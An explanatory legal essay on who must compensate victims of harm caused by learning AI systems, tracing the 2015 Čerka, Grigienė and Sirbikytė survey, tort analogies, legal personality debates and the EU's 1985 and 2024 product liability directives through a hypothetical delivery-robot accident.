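# Who pays when AI causes harm? The 2015 survey of liability rules by Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė

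## What did the 2015 paper ask, and why was the answer unclear?

Civil liability is the part of private law under which one party must pay for harm that another has suffered. Some of it covers broken contracts. The rest, called tort, covers harm between people who may never have met, as when a car hits a cyclist. Traditionally, tort law in Europe has made people pay for harm they caused by behaving badly. It is harder to identify such a person when an artificial intelligence (AI) system keeps learning while it works, because the system can cause harm through behavior that no person chose.

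In *Liability for damages caused by artificial intelligence* (2015), three Lithuanian lawyers, Paulius Čerka, Jurgita Grigienė and Gintarė Sirbikytė, were fairly early in asking who must compensate the victim of such a system. *Computer Law & Security Review* published the article online in April 2015 and in print in volume 31, issue 3, pages 376 to 389. The lawyers' affiliations were the law faculty of Vytautas Magnus University in Kaunas and Čerka's own law office. This account of their views relies on the article's abstract and on later works that cite the article.

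### From learning to damage

Čerka and colleagues describe AI as systems that think and act like a human being, or that think and act rationally. They add that these systems train themselves by storing their own experience, unlike conventional algorithms. This feature matters for liability because such a system can act differently in the same situation, depending on what it did before. Acting rationally would not by itself require new law, since a chess program also acts rationally on its board.

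An AI system learns from experience, acts independently and makes its own decisions in pursuit of goals. Its actions may therefore cause damage "for one reason or another", even if nothing in the machine has broken. Somebody will then have to decide on compensation under existing law.

An AI system can be unpredictable even if it stopped learning before its release, as Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, a paper from the European Commission's research service. Such a "frozen" system may meet a situation that its training data barely covered, or it may have fitted that data so closely that it handles new cases badly, a fault known as overfitting. Some models also carry an internal state from one moment to the next, so the same input can produce two different outputs with no learning in between. The researchers also doubt that regulators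 will let a machine that could injure people change its behavior after certification, and they report a preliminary consensus against it for road vehicles.

So the 2015 definition is narrower than the problem. It describes the hardest case for the law, a machine that keeps learning after it is sold and has changed by the time of the accident. Much of the same difficulty, especially in showing that anyone should have foreseen the harm, also arises with systems that don't learn after they are sold.

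### Why the machine itself cannot pay

A legal subject is a person, or a body such as a company, that can hold rights and duties in law and so can be sued. For Čerka and colleagues, the main issue is that neither national nor international law recognizes AI as a legal subject. A court cannot order the machine to pay, so either someone else must pay or the victim bears the loss.

The premise has held up. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law paper on culpability in AI systems, still describes AI as "mere property" under current law, with no rights or duties and hence no direct liability. *Dirbtinis intelektas ir civilinė atsakomybė* (Juočeris, 2022), a master's thesis at Vilnius University, gives a practical reason to keep it that way. Civil liability exists mainly to compensate, and an AI system has no assets to pay compensation with.

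Lawmakers could change the premise. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced autonomous robots. Čerka and his co-authors examined legal personality separately that year, in *Is it possible to grant legal personality to artificial intelligence software systems?* (2017). The Commission then asked the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies to study liability. The group's report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), concluded that the new status was unnecessary because existing persons or bodies can and should answer for the harm. Writing on Latvian law in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, Kārkliņš (2020) added that the status would restrict claims against the robot's owners. That seems the stronger objection, because a victim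 would be worse off with a claim against an electronic person that has no money than with one against a careless owner who has insurance.

Čerka and colleagues ask who pays for harm caused by AI if the machine cannot. They view AI as a tool of the person it serves, and conclude that vicarious liability and strict liability apply to its actions in some cases. Who pays therefore depends on which cases those are, and that is hard to say because of what an ordinary claim requires.

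### What a victim has to prove

Juočeris lists four conditions for civil liability under Lithuanian law: an unlawful act, fault, damage, and a causal link between the act and the damage. If any one is missing, the claim fails. Other European systems group these conditions a little differently but require much the same things.

An act is unlawful if it breaches a statute, a contract, or the general duty to behave with care. Accident cases mostly depend on that general duty, because no statute lists every careless thing a person might do. Fault means the defendant intended the harm or was careless, and courts judge carelessness against what a reasonably careful person would have done in the circumstances.

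AI changes little about damage, meaning the loss itself. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies found that every European legal system compensates injuries to people and physical property. Compensation for purely financial loss is less certain, so a victim of a self-learning trading algorithm may get nothing even if everyone agrees on what happened.

Causation is harder. Lithuanian courts first ask whether the harm would have happened without the unlawful act. If it would not have, they ask whether the harm is still too remote from the act for the law to connect them. The victim also has to meet the standard of proof, which varies considerably across Europe. Most civil-law countries traditionally require near certainty, or at least a high probability, while common-law countries require only a probability above 50 percent.

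Fault liability, the general rule in Europe, requires all of this. Each alternative drops or shifts one of the requirements.

Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove fault, only that a particular risk for which the law makes the defendant answerable turned into harm. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that the law allows someone to use a dangerous object or run a risky activity for their own purposes, and in exchange that person bears the loss when the risk comes true. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a vehicle is strictly liable for accidents. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies notes that German lawmakers deliberately kept this rule when they adapted the road traffic law to automated driving.

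Under vicarious liability, the defendant pays for a wrong that someone else did, typically an employer for an employee. Product liability requires the producer to pay for damage caused by a defect in the product, even if the producer was not careless. The victim still has to prove the defect, which is not easy when the product has changed since its sale.

Of these rules, the European Union has harmonized only product liability across all sectors. The rest are largely national law, with exceptions in fields such as data protection, so the same accident can lead to different legal outcomes in different member states.

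### A delivery robot and three defendants

An invented example shows how an injury can fall outside fault liability. A developer builds a sidewalk delivery robot and sells it in sound condition to a leasing firm. The firm, as owner, leases it to a grocery shop. The shop, as user, loads the robot and sends it out each morning. The robot learns from its daily routes that a narrow passage behind a row of houses saves time, and it starts to go that way. Nobody programmed or forbade the shortcut. One afternoon the robot hits a pedestrian stepping out of a back gate, and she breaks her wrist.

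She has no contract with any of the three, so her claim lies in tort. Damage is plain. The rest is not.

To win against the developer, she would have to show that it designed, tested or sold the robot carelessly, but the robot was sound when it left the developer's hands. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies noted that if the law permits the technology and the developer used state-of-the-art knowledge at launch, the system's later choices may not result from any flaw in the original design. A court will also normally blame a defendant only for results the defendant could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite the 2015 article when they write that a claimant would find it very difficult to prove careless design or a defect in a system that keeps learning, and especially to prove that the problem already existed when the system left its provider.

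The pedestrian can reasonably reply that the developer was careless to sell a robot that would keep learning on public streets, with no limits on what it could learn. The developer could not have foreseen this passage and this gate, but it could surely have foreseen that a robot that learns routes would learn a bad one. The Expert Group asked whether marketing such a system could itself be a breach of duty, but left the question open. The pedestrian has a claim against the developer only if a court decides that it can, however clearly the robot caused the harm.

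The owner seems even less likely to be liable. It bought a lawful machine in good order and leased it to an ordinary business. It would be at fault if it had skipped repairs, ignored a safety update or known that the shop was reckless, but none of that happened here. Kārkliņš reports the view that if even the developer cannot anticipate the harm, other people are even less able to. This is convincing for a leasing firm that never sees the robot at work.

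It is less convincing for the shop. Although the developer knows how the robot learns, the shop is better placed to notice what it has learned. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended that anyone who uses such technology have a duty to select, operate, monitor and maintain it properly. The shop chose a suitable robot and kept it in repair, so the claim depends on whether it monitored the robot properly. The pedestrian has a good case if the route log showed the robot in the passage every day for three weeks and nobody checked. She probably has no case if the robot first used the passage that afternoon, or if the lease gave the shop no access to the log.

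In between, nobody really knows how closely a shop must watch a machine that it leased to avoid having someone walk the route. Courts usually answer such questions from experience of how careful people behave, but there is little such experience with these machines. The Expert Group pointed to the lack of well-established models of proper functioning and thought that legal rules on the point might take years to emerge.

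Even a careless defendant could also argue that the system's autonomous decision caused the harm. Kārkliņš suggests that a court might treat such a decision as an external cause, which breaks the link between the human's conduct and the harm. The robot's choice of the passage would then break the link between the shop's inattention and the broken wrist. This argument should worry victims, but it fits poorly with the premise that the robot is a thing. If the shop had a duty to watch for bad routes, then a bad route is the danger that the duty was meant to prevent, and it would be odd if that route excused the shop's failure to watch.

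Fernández Llorca and colleagues write that, to prove fault in a case like this, an expert would need technical documentation, the relevant data, and the system's logs for the few minutes before and after the accident. The pedestrian has none of these. Analysis is also expensive, and she must decide whether to pay for it before she knows whether it will help.

Some countries, including Lithuania, soften this by presuming fault, so that the defendant has to show that it took care. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed a similar reversal of the burden of proof for AI wherever proving fault would be disproportionately difficult or costly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to ease the victim's burden of proof, but later withdrew it from its work programme. Many members of the European Parliament criticized the withdrawal, according to Agence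 Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes*.

Easier proof would help the pedestrian only if someone had been careless and she could not prove it. If the developer built the robot well, the owner maintained it and the shop checked its routes as often as could reasonably be expected, each could rebut the presumption, and under fault liability she would bear the cost of her broken wrist herself.

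## Is an AI system like an employee, a child, an animal or a tool?

The pedestrian needs a rule that makes someone pay even if nobody was careless. Čerka and colleagues look for one in the law on tools. They argue that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results, because a tool has no "independent volition". Under this view, which they call AI-as-Tool, the person an AI system serves is responsible for its results. No law dealt directly with AI in 2015, so they support their argument with article 12 of a 2005 treaty on electronic contracts. They read it as making a person responsible for any message from a computer programmed on that person's behalf.

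### Where the rule comes from

The rule is in the explanatory note to the treaty, not in Article 12 itself. The secretariat of UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, wrote the note, which is printed with the treaty in UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007). Article 12 only stops courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an automated system made it and no human reviewed each step.

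A note of this kind is commentary and not part of the articles that states accept when they join a treaty. The secretariat presented its draft of the note in UNCITRAL's *Legal aspects of electronic commerce* (2006), after the commission had approved the treaty's text. A court might use the note to understand article 12, but could hardly treat it as a source of liability.

The note is also awkward support for a theory about learning machines. Just before the passage on responsibility, the secretariat explained that lawyers attribute a system's actions to a person on the assumption that the system stays within its preset programming. It added that AI might one day let a computer learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions. Čerka and colleagues define AI in roughly that way, so they apply the principle to machines for which the secretariat thought the assumption behind it might not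 hold. UNCITRAL had also rejected the comparison between an automated system and a sales agent. Vicarious liability, which Čerka and colleagues go on to derive from AI-as-Tool, depends on a rather similar comparison.

Even taken at face value, the principle doesn't settle who pays for harm caused by the delivery robot. The note refers in one paragraph to the person on whose behalf a computer "was programmed", and in the next to the entity on whose behalf it "is operated". A company that runs its own ordering software fits both descriptions, but the robot was programmed for its developer and is operated by the shop.

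### Can a contract rule protect a stranger?

The treaty covers communications about making or performing a contract between parties in different countries. The pedestrian made no contract, and the collision wasn't a communication, so Article 12 can apply to her case only by analogy.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because treating an act as the shop's own can settle liability in contract but usually not in tort. If the shop's software orders 500 crates of apples and a court treats the order as the shop's, the shop owes the price, because it chose to deal through software and the supplier relied on the order. But a shopkeeper who pushed a trolley down the passage and hit the pedestrian would normally be liable only if he had been careless. So even if a court treats the robot's turn into the passage as the shop's own act, the pedestrian still has to prove fault or find a rule that doesn't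 require it. The tool view does help her by preventing the shop from blaming the robot's autonomous choice as an external cause.

UNCITRAL has since written a rule that would have supported the 2015 survey's argument better. In July 2024 it adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can enact, and the UN General Assembly recommended it that December. The model law expressly covers non-deterministic systems. Article 7 attributes a system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure.

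UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the model law lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited. These factors point to the shop, as the robot's user, though the developer would be a stronger candidate if it had kept control of how the robot learns its routes.

But article 7 leaves liability to other law. UNCITRAL explains that attribution links an output to a person rather than to the system, and does not determine the legal consequences. Under the optional article 8, even the other party to the contract can't rely on an action by the system that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

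UNCITRAL suggests that the model law's concepts may guide states in applying the law outside contracts. A tort court could therefore borrow the idea that the robot's acts are the shop's acts, but it would have to find the duty to pay elsewhere.

### Four people who answer for others

Tort law already makes some people pay for harm done by those they employ, raise or keep.

An employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the work. The usual reasons are that the business directs the work and profits from it. The victim does not have to show that the employer was careless, although in Germany an employer can escape tort liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee with care. If the robot were treated as an employee, the shop would be the employer because it gave the robot its job, and a bad shortcut during a delivery would still be part of that job. The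 pedestrian would no longer have to argue about how often the shop should have read the route log, at least outside Germany. The developer and the leasing firm would not be liable under this analogy because neither directs the deliveries.

Parents are in a different position, since their liability often depends on supervision. German law presumes that parents supervised a minor child badly unless they prove otherwise. French courts have gone further, holding parents liable without fault since 1997 and, since 2001, even when the child's act was not wrongful. Such rules are based on the idea that children cannot fully answer for themselves, while parents can guide and watch them.

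It is hard to say who the robot's parent is. The developer shaped its abilities, but the shop sees it every day. If the shop is the parent, the German rule would make the shop pay unless it could show that it had watched the robot's routes properly, while the French rule would make it pay either way.

In *Killer robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) used the same comparison to argue against blaming developers. He wrote that holding programmers responsible for an autonomous system would be like holding parents responsible for children who have left their care. The more a system learns from its surroundings, the less its programmers can predict or control what it does. He added that if the programmers have warned buyers that the system may choose wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever deploys it.

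Sparrow was writing about moral responsibility for war crimes committed by autonomous weapons. Punishing someone for what they could not control is unjust, but a business can be asked to pay for a broken wrist without being blamed for it. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, IEET, a technology-ethics institute, makes the related point that the debate often neglects legal doctrine, which has long dealt with people who direct the actions of others. Still, the comparison to the parent of an adult fits a developer that sells a robot and never touches it again, but not one that sends out weekly updates and collects the robot's data.

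Animals come closest to AI in legal status. As *Operational Agency* explains, an animal is property and can't be a defendant, so a victim sues its owner or keeper. Keepers of dangerous wild animals are commonly liable without fault. Some countries apply the same rule to pets, while common-law courts traditionally asked whether the keeper knew that the particular animal was dangerous. In either case, the keeper has chosen to bring a creature that moves on its own into contact with other people. As the robot's keeper, the shop would pay under the stricter rule. Under the common-law rule, the pedestrian would have to show that the shop knew of the robot's dangerous behavior, and three weeks of unread logs might not prove that.

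Richard Kelley and colleagues developed this comparison in *Liability in robotics: An international perspective on robots as animals* (2010). They likened robots to dogs, distinguished dangerous robots from safe ones, and suggested that it might be appropriate to ban or restrict the dangerous ones, as with dangerous dogs.

The proposal has the advantage of letting most robots operate freely. But people know roughly what a dog will do because they have kept dogs for thousands of years, and they have no such experience with a new kind of robot. An update can also make every robot of one model dangerous overnight. A bigger problem with the comparison is that dogs have no developer. A rule modeled on animals puts the cost on the shop, which probably understands the robot's learning least of the three, and leaves it to recover the money from the others if it can.

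The last analogy comes from ancient Rome, where slaves had no legal personality but did business for their masters. *Operational Agency* describes two claims that creditors had against the master. He was fully liable if he had ordered the transaction. Otherwise he was liable only up to the value of the *peculium*, a fund he let the slave manage. A similar fund could back the contracts an AI system makes.

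But the pedestrian was injured, and Roman law had a separate "noxal" claim for injuries. The master could either pay for the harm or hand the slave over to the victim. Of the four analogies, only this one would make the leasing firm liable, as the robot's owner. The firm could then settle the claim by giving the pedestrian the used robot, however bad her injury.

*Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (Heine and Quintavalla, 2023) calls it too far-fetched to treat Roman law as a blueprint, first of all because slaves were human beings who could think and feel. The paper draws instead on the way several remedies existed side by side in Rome, and on how rules gradually developed for dividing the risks between owners and the people who dealt with their slaves.

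### Decisions without a will

Čerka and colleagues write that AI can make "individual decisions", but base their argument on the rule that a tool has no volition. Both statements can be true. A route planner picks one street out of several, which an engineer would call a decision, but it doesn't want anything and can't take on a legal duty. UNCITRAL's model law deliberately refers to a system's "actions" rather than its "decisions", so that nobody infers an independent will. It treats the person who deploys the system as the decision-maker.

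This removes the contradiction but not the worry behind it. People are responsible for what they do with a hammer mainly because they control where it goes. The hammer's lack of will seems to matter less. A robot that finds its own shortcut has no will either, but the shop did not direct it to take that route. Cofone (2018) quotes a European Parliament report to the effect that the more autonomous robots are, the less they are "simple tools in the hands of other actors", and the less adequate the ordinary liability rules become.

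Sparrow rejects one possible defense of the tool view, the comparison of a robot to a gun, for weapons that choose their own targets. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible when they do. Applying the same reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets would make the officer answer for choices he did not control.

That is a good reason not to call the officer a war criminal, but a much weaker reason not to make the shop pay. The shop saved money by sending out a machine that it knew picks its own routes, while the pedestrian had no say. This argument depends only on the shop's choice to run the risk, so it works whether or not the robot has volition. It is an argument for strict liability, and AI-as-Tool adds little to it.

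### A wrong without a wrongdoer

AI-as-Tool does not lead to vicarious liability without some further argument. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong, and if the robot is merely a tool, there is no other party. A builder who drops a hammer on someone, for example, is liable for his own carelessness, so his liability is not vicarious. The Lithuanian Civil Code makes employers liable for harm that arises from the fault of their employees, but a machine that is not a legal subject owes nobody a duty of care, so it cannot breach one.

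One such argument is to judge the robot as if it were a human courier. If a courier carelessly rushed past a back gate without looking, the shop would have to pay. It is hard to see why the pedestrian should be worse off because the shop leased a robot instead of hiring a person. The comparison works less well where machines and people fail differently, since a robot may brake faster than any human but fail to recognize a gate that a child would notice.

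Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, has proposed a similar "Labor Model" for companies. As Brady describes it in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, an algorithm counts as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The algorithm's lack of a mind doesn't rule this out, because the law already attributes knowledge and intent to companies, which have no minds either. Brady, a graduate student writing mainly about corporate crime, objects that a human employee can depart from the company's design, whereas an AI system is an extension of it. Brady therefore argues that treating the system as a rogue employee when it causes harm stretches the doctrine too far, and that the law should treat it as part of the company.

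The objection is reasonable for the case Brady has in mind, a firm that builds its own AI for its own purposes. It doesn't fit the grocery shop, which didn't design the robot. It also gives too little weight to learning. Nobody designed the shortcut, and in that respect the robot is rather like an employee who comes up with a bad idea on their own.

Petrek (2025), in *Liability for AI as for an Assistant or a Trainee?*, compares a lawyer's liability for using a language model with liability for an assistant or a trainee under Slovak law, and tends to think the rules need no fundamental change. But his main concern is lawyers who rely on AI output without checking it, as when they cite invented cases in court. In such cases the lawyer was careless, so it is easy to show that a person did something wrong. The analogy matters most when no person did, and his example does not test that.

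*Operational Agency* instead proposes using the machine's behavior as evidence of human fault. A court would look at the goals the system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and trace these back to the people who made the relevant choices. If the robot's records showed that it put speed first and had no rule about gates, they would count against whoever set those priorities. This could well help the pedestrian against the developer. But it is only a way of proving fault, so if everyone's choices were reasonable, she would still have no claim.

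The rules on animals, and the French rule on parents, avoid the difficulty because they don't require a wrong by the animal or the child. A legislature could write the same kind of rule for robots, but that would be strict liability even if the legislature called it something else.

### Making the machine a legal person

If the difficulty is a missing wrongdoer, a legislature could also create one by giving AI systems legal personality. Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė took up this idea two years after their article on damages. According to Osmani (2020), in *The Complexity of Criminal Liability of AI Systems*, they argued that AI systems need recognition as legal entities because such systems interact with legal subjects. Since AI systems cannot express their will as humans do, they proposed treating the systems as artificial subjects, by analogy with companies. They concluded that such a subject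 need only have the rights and duties that legislators strictly define, which may differ from those of other persons.

Even a narrow duty of care would close the gap in vicarious liability. The robot could then commit a wrong, and the shop could be liable for it as employer, even if the robot had no money. This may be the best use for legal personality in tort law, but a legislature could get the same result more simply by making a business pay whenever its machine falls below the standard expected of a human doing the same job.

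Treating a robot like a company could also leave victims worse off. Heine and Quintavalla recall that lawmakers introduced the limited liability company some 200 years ago to help raise capital for industry and colonial trade. It attracted investors because they could lose only what they had put in. Giving a robot the same status could limit the pedestrian's claims, as Kārkliņš warned, unless the law also required the robot to carry funds or insurance. Unlike a company, a robot also has no directors or employees whose carelessness a court can examine.

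In 2019, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies saw no need to make AI systems legal persons, since existing people and companies can be held responsible for the harm. Fernández Llorca and colleagues agree, and would close any remaining gap with new laws directed at people rather than by creating a new kind of legal person. In the delivery robot example, the cost still has to be divided among three businesses, and making the robot an electronic person would not make that easier.

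Others object to legal status for robots on principle. Osmani reports that Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, argued in a 2018 open letter to the European Commission that such status would conflict with human rights such as dignity. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that deny AI personhood, as *Operational Agency* notes, so a victim there has to sue a human being or an organization.

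## Can product liability cover a system that learns after it is sold?

If the robot was defective, product liability would make its developer pay for the broken wrist, even if the developer had been careful. When the 2015 article appeared, *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) set the European rules. Its successor, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The old rules continue to apply to robots sold before then.

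The abstract of the 2015 article does not mention the 1985 directive, so we can't tell from it what Čerka and colleagues concluded about the directive. The main difficulty in applying the old rules to a system that learns is deciding whether a defect already existed when the system was sold.

### The 1985 rules

A directive is an EU law that member states must write into their own law. Under this one, a producer is liable for damage caused by a defect in its product. The producer may be the manufacturer of the finished product, a component or a raw material, or a company that puts its name on the product as if it were the maker. Importers count as producers too, even if they import a product only to lease it out. So if the leasing firm had imported the robot from outside the EU, it would be liable alongside the developer, but the shop would not be, because it only uses the robot.

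A product is any movable thing or electricity. The Council did not mention software. Rimkutė (2024), in *Shaping Civil Liability in the Digital Age*, notes that the word "movable" could limit the law to tangible objects, while Lerch, in *All Agents Created Equal?*, says it is widely accepted that software is a product. The dispute hardly matters for the robot, because it is a movable thing with software inside. It would matter if a separate company had written the navigation software and delivered it over the internet, because the pedestrian might then have no product claim against that company.

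A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, what use one could reasonably expect, and when it went into circulation. The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect, and the causal link between them.

Even then, the producer can escape liability by proving one of several defenses. One is that the defect probably did not exist when the producer put the product into circulation. Another, called the development risk defense, is that scientific and technical knowledge at that time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Other defenses include showing that the defect resulted from obeying mandatory regulations.

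Lithuanian law added an obstacle. The current rules apply only to products acquired for consumption and not for business, according to the Government of Lithuania's *Aiškinamasis raštas*, an explanatory note to the bill that will replace them. The leasing firm bought the robot for business, so the pedestrian might have no product liability claim at all in the authors' own country, although the 1985 directive has no such limit for personal injuries.

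### What exactly was the defect?

If the robot hit the pedestrian because it failed to notice her, and a well-made robot would have noticed her, she can point to an ordinary defect that probably existed at the time of sale. But if no robot could have stopped in time, the problem is that the robot was going through the passage at that speed, and it learned to go there after the sale.

The Council tied the test for a defect to the safety that the public at large may expect, not to the product's fitness for use. That public includes the people who live behind the passage, who did not ask for faster grocery deliveries. The developer is right that customers bought the robot because it finds quicker routes, but this does not settle whether it is defective. Lerch similarly distinguishes whether software is correct in an engineer's sense, meaning that it does what its specification requires, from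 whether it is defective in law.

It is less clear how much safety people may expect of a machine. Fernández Llorca and colleagues recall a 1957 American case about a driver who hit a pedestrian who was crossing improperly. The court reasoned that even an efficient driver is not a mechanical robot capable of avoiding such an accident, which suggests that people may expect more of an actual robot. But one collision does not prove a defect, because even a reasonably safe robot will eventually hit someone.

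Lerch explains that courts have made the test more concrete by weighing the size of the danger against the cost of avoiding it. Manufacturers generally have to take only those safety measures whose cost is in reasonable proportion to their usefulness. The pedestrian's best argument is therefore that the developer left out a rule requiring the robot to slow to a crawl wherever it can't see around a corner. Makers of self-driving cars have traditionally coded traffic rules explicitly, as limits on the parts of the system that learn, and the robot's developer could have done the same. The rule would probably cost little, and it would work in passages the developer had never heard of.

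This argument also helps the pedestrian show that the defect existed when the robot was sold. The developer would say the defect came later, because the robot had no preference for the passage at the time of sale. The pedestrian would say the robot lacked the safety rule from the start. Both descriptions are accurate, and the 1985 directive doesn't settle which one a court should use. If she describes the defect more broadly, as an ability to learn dangerous routes, it certainly existed at the time of sale, but then she has to explain why a feature that customers paid for is a defect.

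Whether the development risk defense applies also depends on how the problem is described, because the developer could have anticipated bad routes in general but not this particular one.

Osmani writes that a plaintiff may find it very difficult to prove that an AI system was already defective when it left its manufacturer. The 1985 directive does not require the plaintiff to prove this. The pedestrian has to prove that the robot was defective, and the developer has to prove that the defect probably arose later. But a developer with clean test results from the day of sale may well be able to do so, and the pedestrian would then need her own evidence to rebut it.

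### Why unpredictability makes proof hard

Fernández Llorca and colleagues studied the problem of proof by constructing three cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. They chose recent technology that might reach the market fairly soon and could physically harm bystanders. Earlier studies had mostly dealt with the law or insurance, but Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined the technical work of an expert who has to prove fault or a defect. They assumed the best case for the victim, in which the defendant cooperates and hands over documentation, training data and logs.

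The researchers say four features of certain AI systems make proof harder. One is a lack of causality. The systems learn statistical patterns rather than causes, so they often do badly when conditions differ even slightly from their training data. A vision system, for example, may fail to recognize a familiar object in new light. The others are opacity, unpredictability, and the ability to keep learning in use. Complexity and autonomy also make proof harder, but the researchers point out that conventional machines can have these too.

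All of this would hurt the pedestrian's claim. To show a defect, her expert would like to send the robot past the gate again and see whether it repeats the mistake, but a robot that has kept learning has changed since it hit her. The developer's own tests are of little help, because the amount of data needed to represent a problem grows exponentially with the number of input variables, and no one can test every combination of street, light and pedestrian. To show causation, the expert has to work out what the robot would have done without the defect, which is guesswork if nobody can explain why it chose the passage. To show when the defect arose, the expert needs a copy of the software from the day of sale and a record of every change since.

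Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that lawmakers need to revise liability rules to ease the burden of proof on victims. Because they analyse constructed cases rather than court data, their study can show that an expert might get stuck even with the defendant's full cooperation, but not how often real victims lose for this reason. Researchers who want to illustrate a difficulty also tend to choose cases in which it arises.

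### What the 2024 directive changes

Under the new directive, the injured person still has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. But the European Parliament and Council changed most of the rules that weakened the pedestrian's claim.

Software is now expressly a product, unless it is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the developer had built defective navigation software from another company into the robot, the developer and that company would both be liable, and the pedestrian could claim the full amount from either.

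When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. The article does not specify how much this should count, but the preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm this behavior causes. The preamble is not binding on its own, but courts use it to interpret the articles, so the developer could hardly defend the shortcut as normal operation.

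The biggest change is that a product now stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates, either itself or through someone else. During that period, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect comes from software or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If the developer can still update the robot, it no longer matters that the robot had not seen the passage when it was sold.

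The developer might argue that the shortcut is data from the shop's rounds and not software. That argument seems weak, because the software turned the data into a route. A robot that learns offline and that the developer cannot update is a more serious problem. The old defense still applies in that case, so a developer could reduce its liability by giving up the ability to update its robots, even though updates could make them safer. A court might respond by treating a robot that learns but cannot be corrected as defective from the start.

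The developer also owes the pedestrian the same amount even though nobody at the shop read the route log, because under both directives a third party's part in the accident does not reduce what the producer owes the victim. The developer may be able to recover some of the money from the shop afterwards, depending on national law.

### Evidence, presumptions and the remaining defense

Once the pedestrian has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court has to limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective. She can request disclosure this way only from a defendant, though. The shop is not liable under the directive, so if the important log is on the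 shop's computer, she has to get it under national procedural law.

While the directive was still a proposal, Rimkutė objected that defendants would have no duty to keep records. Discussing similar rules in a parallel proposal, she also warned that victims might need expensive experts to understand what they received, and that defendants might swamp them with data. The final directive lets courts order a party to present evidence in an easily understandable form if the cost and effort are proportionate. The courts' powers will vary by country. According to the law firm Covington (2025), whose account runs to June 2026, Denmark's bill would let courts make a defendant compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's would not.

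A court must also presume a defect if the pedestrian shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or that an obvious malfunction injured her. Neither ground fits well when the robot was working as usual on a path it was allowed to use. A presumption for technically complex cases would help her more. If she faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link despite disclosure, the court must presume it once she shows that it is likely.

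The robot's unpredictability now partly helps her case. If her own expert testified that nobody could reconstruct the robot's choice, she would probably have lost under the old rules, but that testimony now gives her half of what she needs for the presumption. This is a large concession to victims in countries that normally require proof to near certainty, although the developer may still rebut the presumption.

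The development risk defense remains, but it now also takes into account what could be discovered scientifically while the product was within the manufacturer's control. The developer would struggle to use this defense if the robot had taken the passage every day for three weeks and sent back its data. Countries may depart from the defense within limits. Covington found that nine countries had chosen to keep it, including Germany, Hungary and Sweden, while Finland's bill left it out. A defect that nobody could have discovered might therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Sweden.

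None of this helps the pedestrian if the robot was as safe as anyone could expect and the accident was bad luck. She is still better off than she would be in Canada, where, according to Sarabdeen's *AI product liability under EU and Canadian laws* (2026), a claim over an AI product currently has to be based on negligence.

### When the new rules start

The new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products marketed on 9 December under neither directive, but a correction in May 2026 closed the gap. A robot sold on 8 December normally stays under the 1985 rules, even if it doesn't learn a bad shortcut until 2030.

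Member states have until 9 December to change their laws. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026) reports that Hungary finished first and published its act in December 2025. By June 2026, Covington had counted published bills in nine other countries. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian who builds software, writes in the blog post *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. The delay matters because a victim cannot rely directly on a directive against a private company. Courts in a late country can only interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

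Lithuania's Justice Ministry has drafted a bill that would take effect on 9 December, according to the Lithuanian government's table comparing the bill with the directive, *Direktyvos (ES) 2024/2853 ir nacionalinių teisės aktų ir jų projektų atitikties lentelė*. It is unclear whether parliament has passed the bill. It would let any injured individual claim, not only consumers, which would remove the obstacle the pedestrian now faces there. It would also end Lithuania's special liability for defective services, because the new directive bars countries from giving victims more protection than it does, except where it expressly permits this.

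### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Product liability does not cover a shop that uses the system. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have covered users as well as developers. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and victims would have benefited from a rebuttable presumption of causality.

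Rimkutė sets out the basic conditions for that presumption: the defendant had to be at fault, it had to be reasonable to believe that this fault influenced the system's output, and the output had to have caused the damage. If the pedestrian had proved that the shop should have checked the route log, a court could have presumed that the shop's failure to check it led the robot to turn into the passage.

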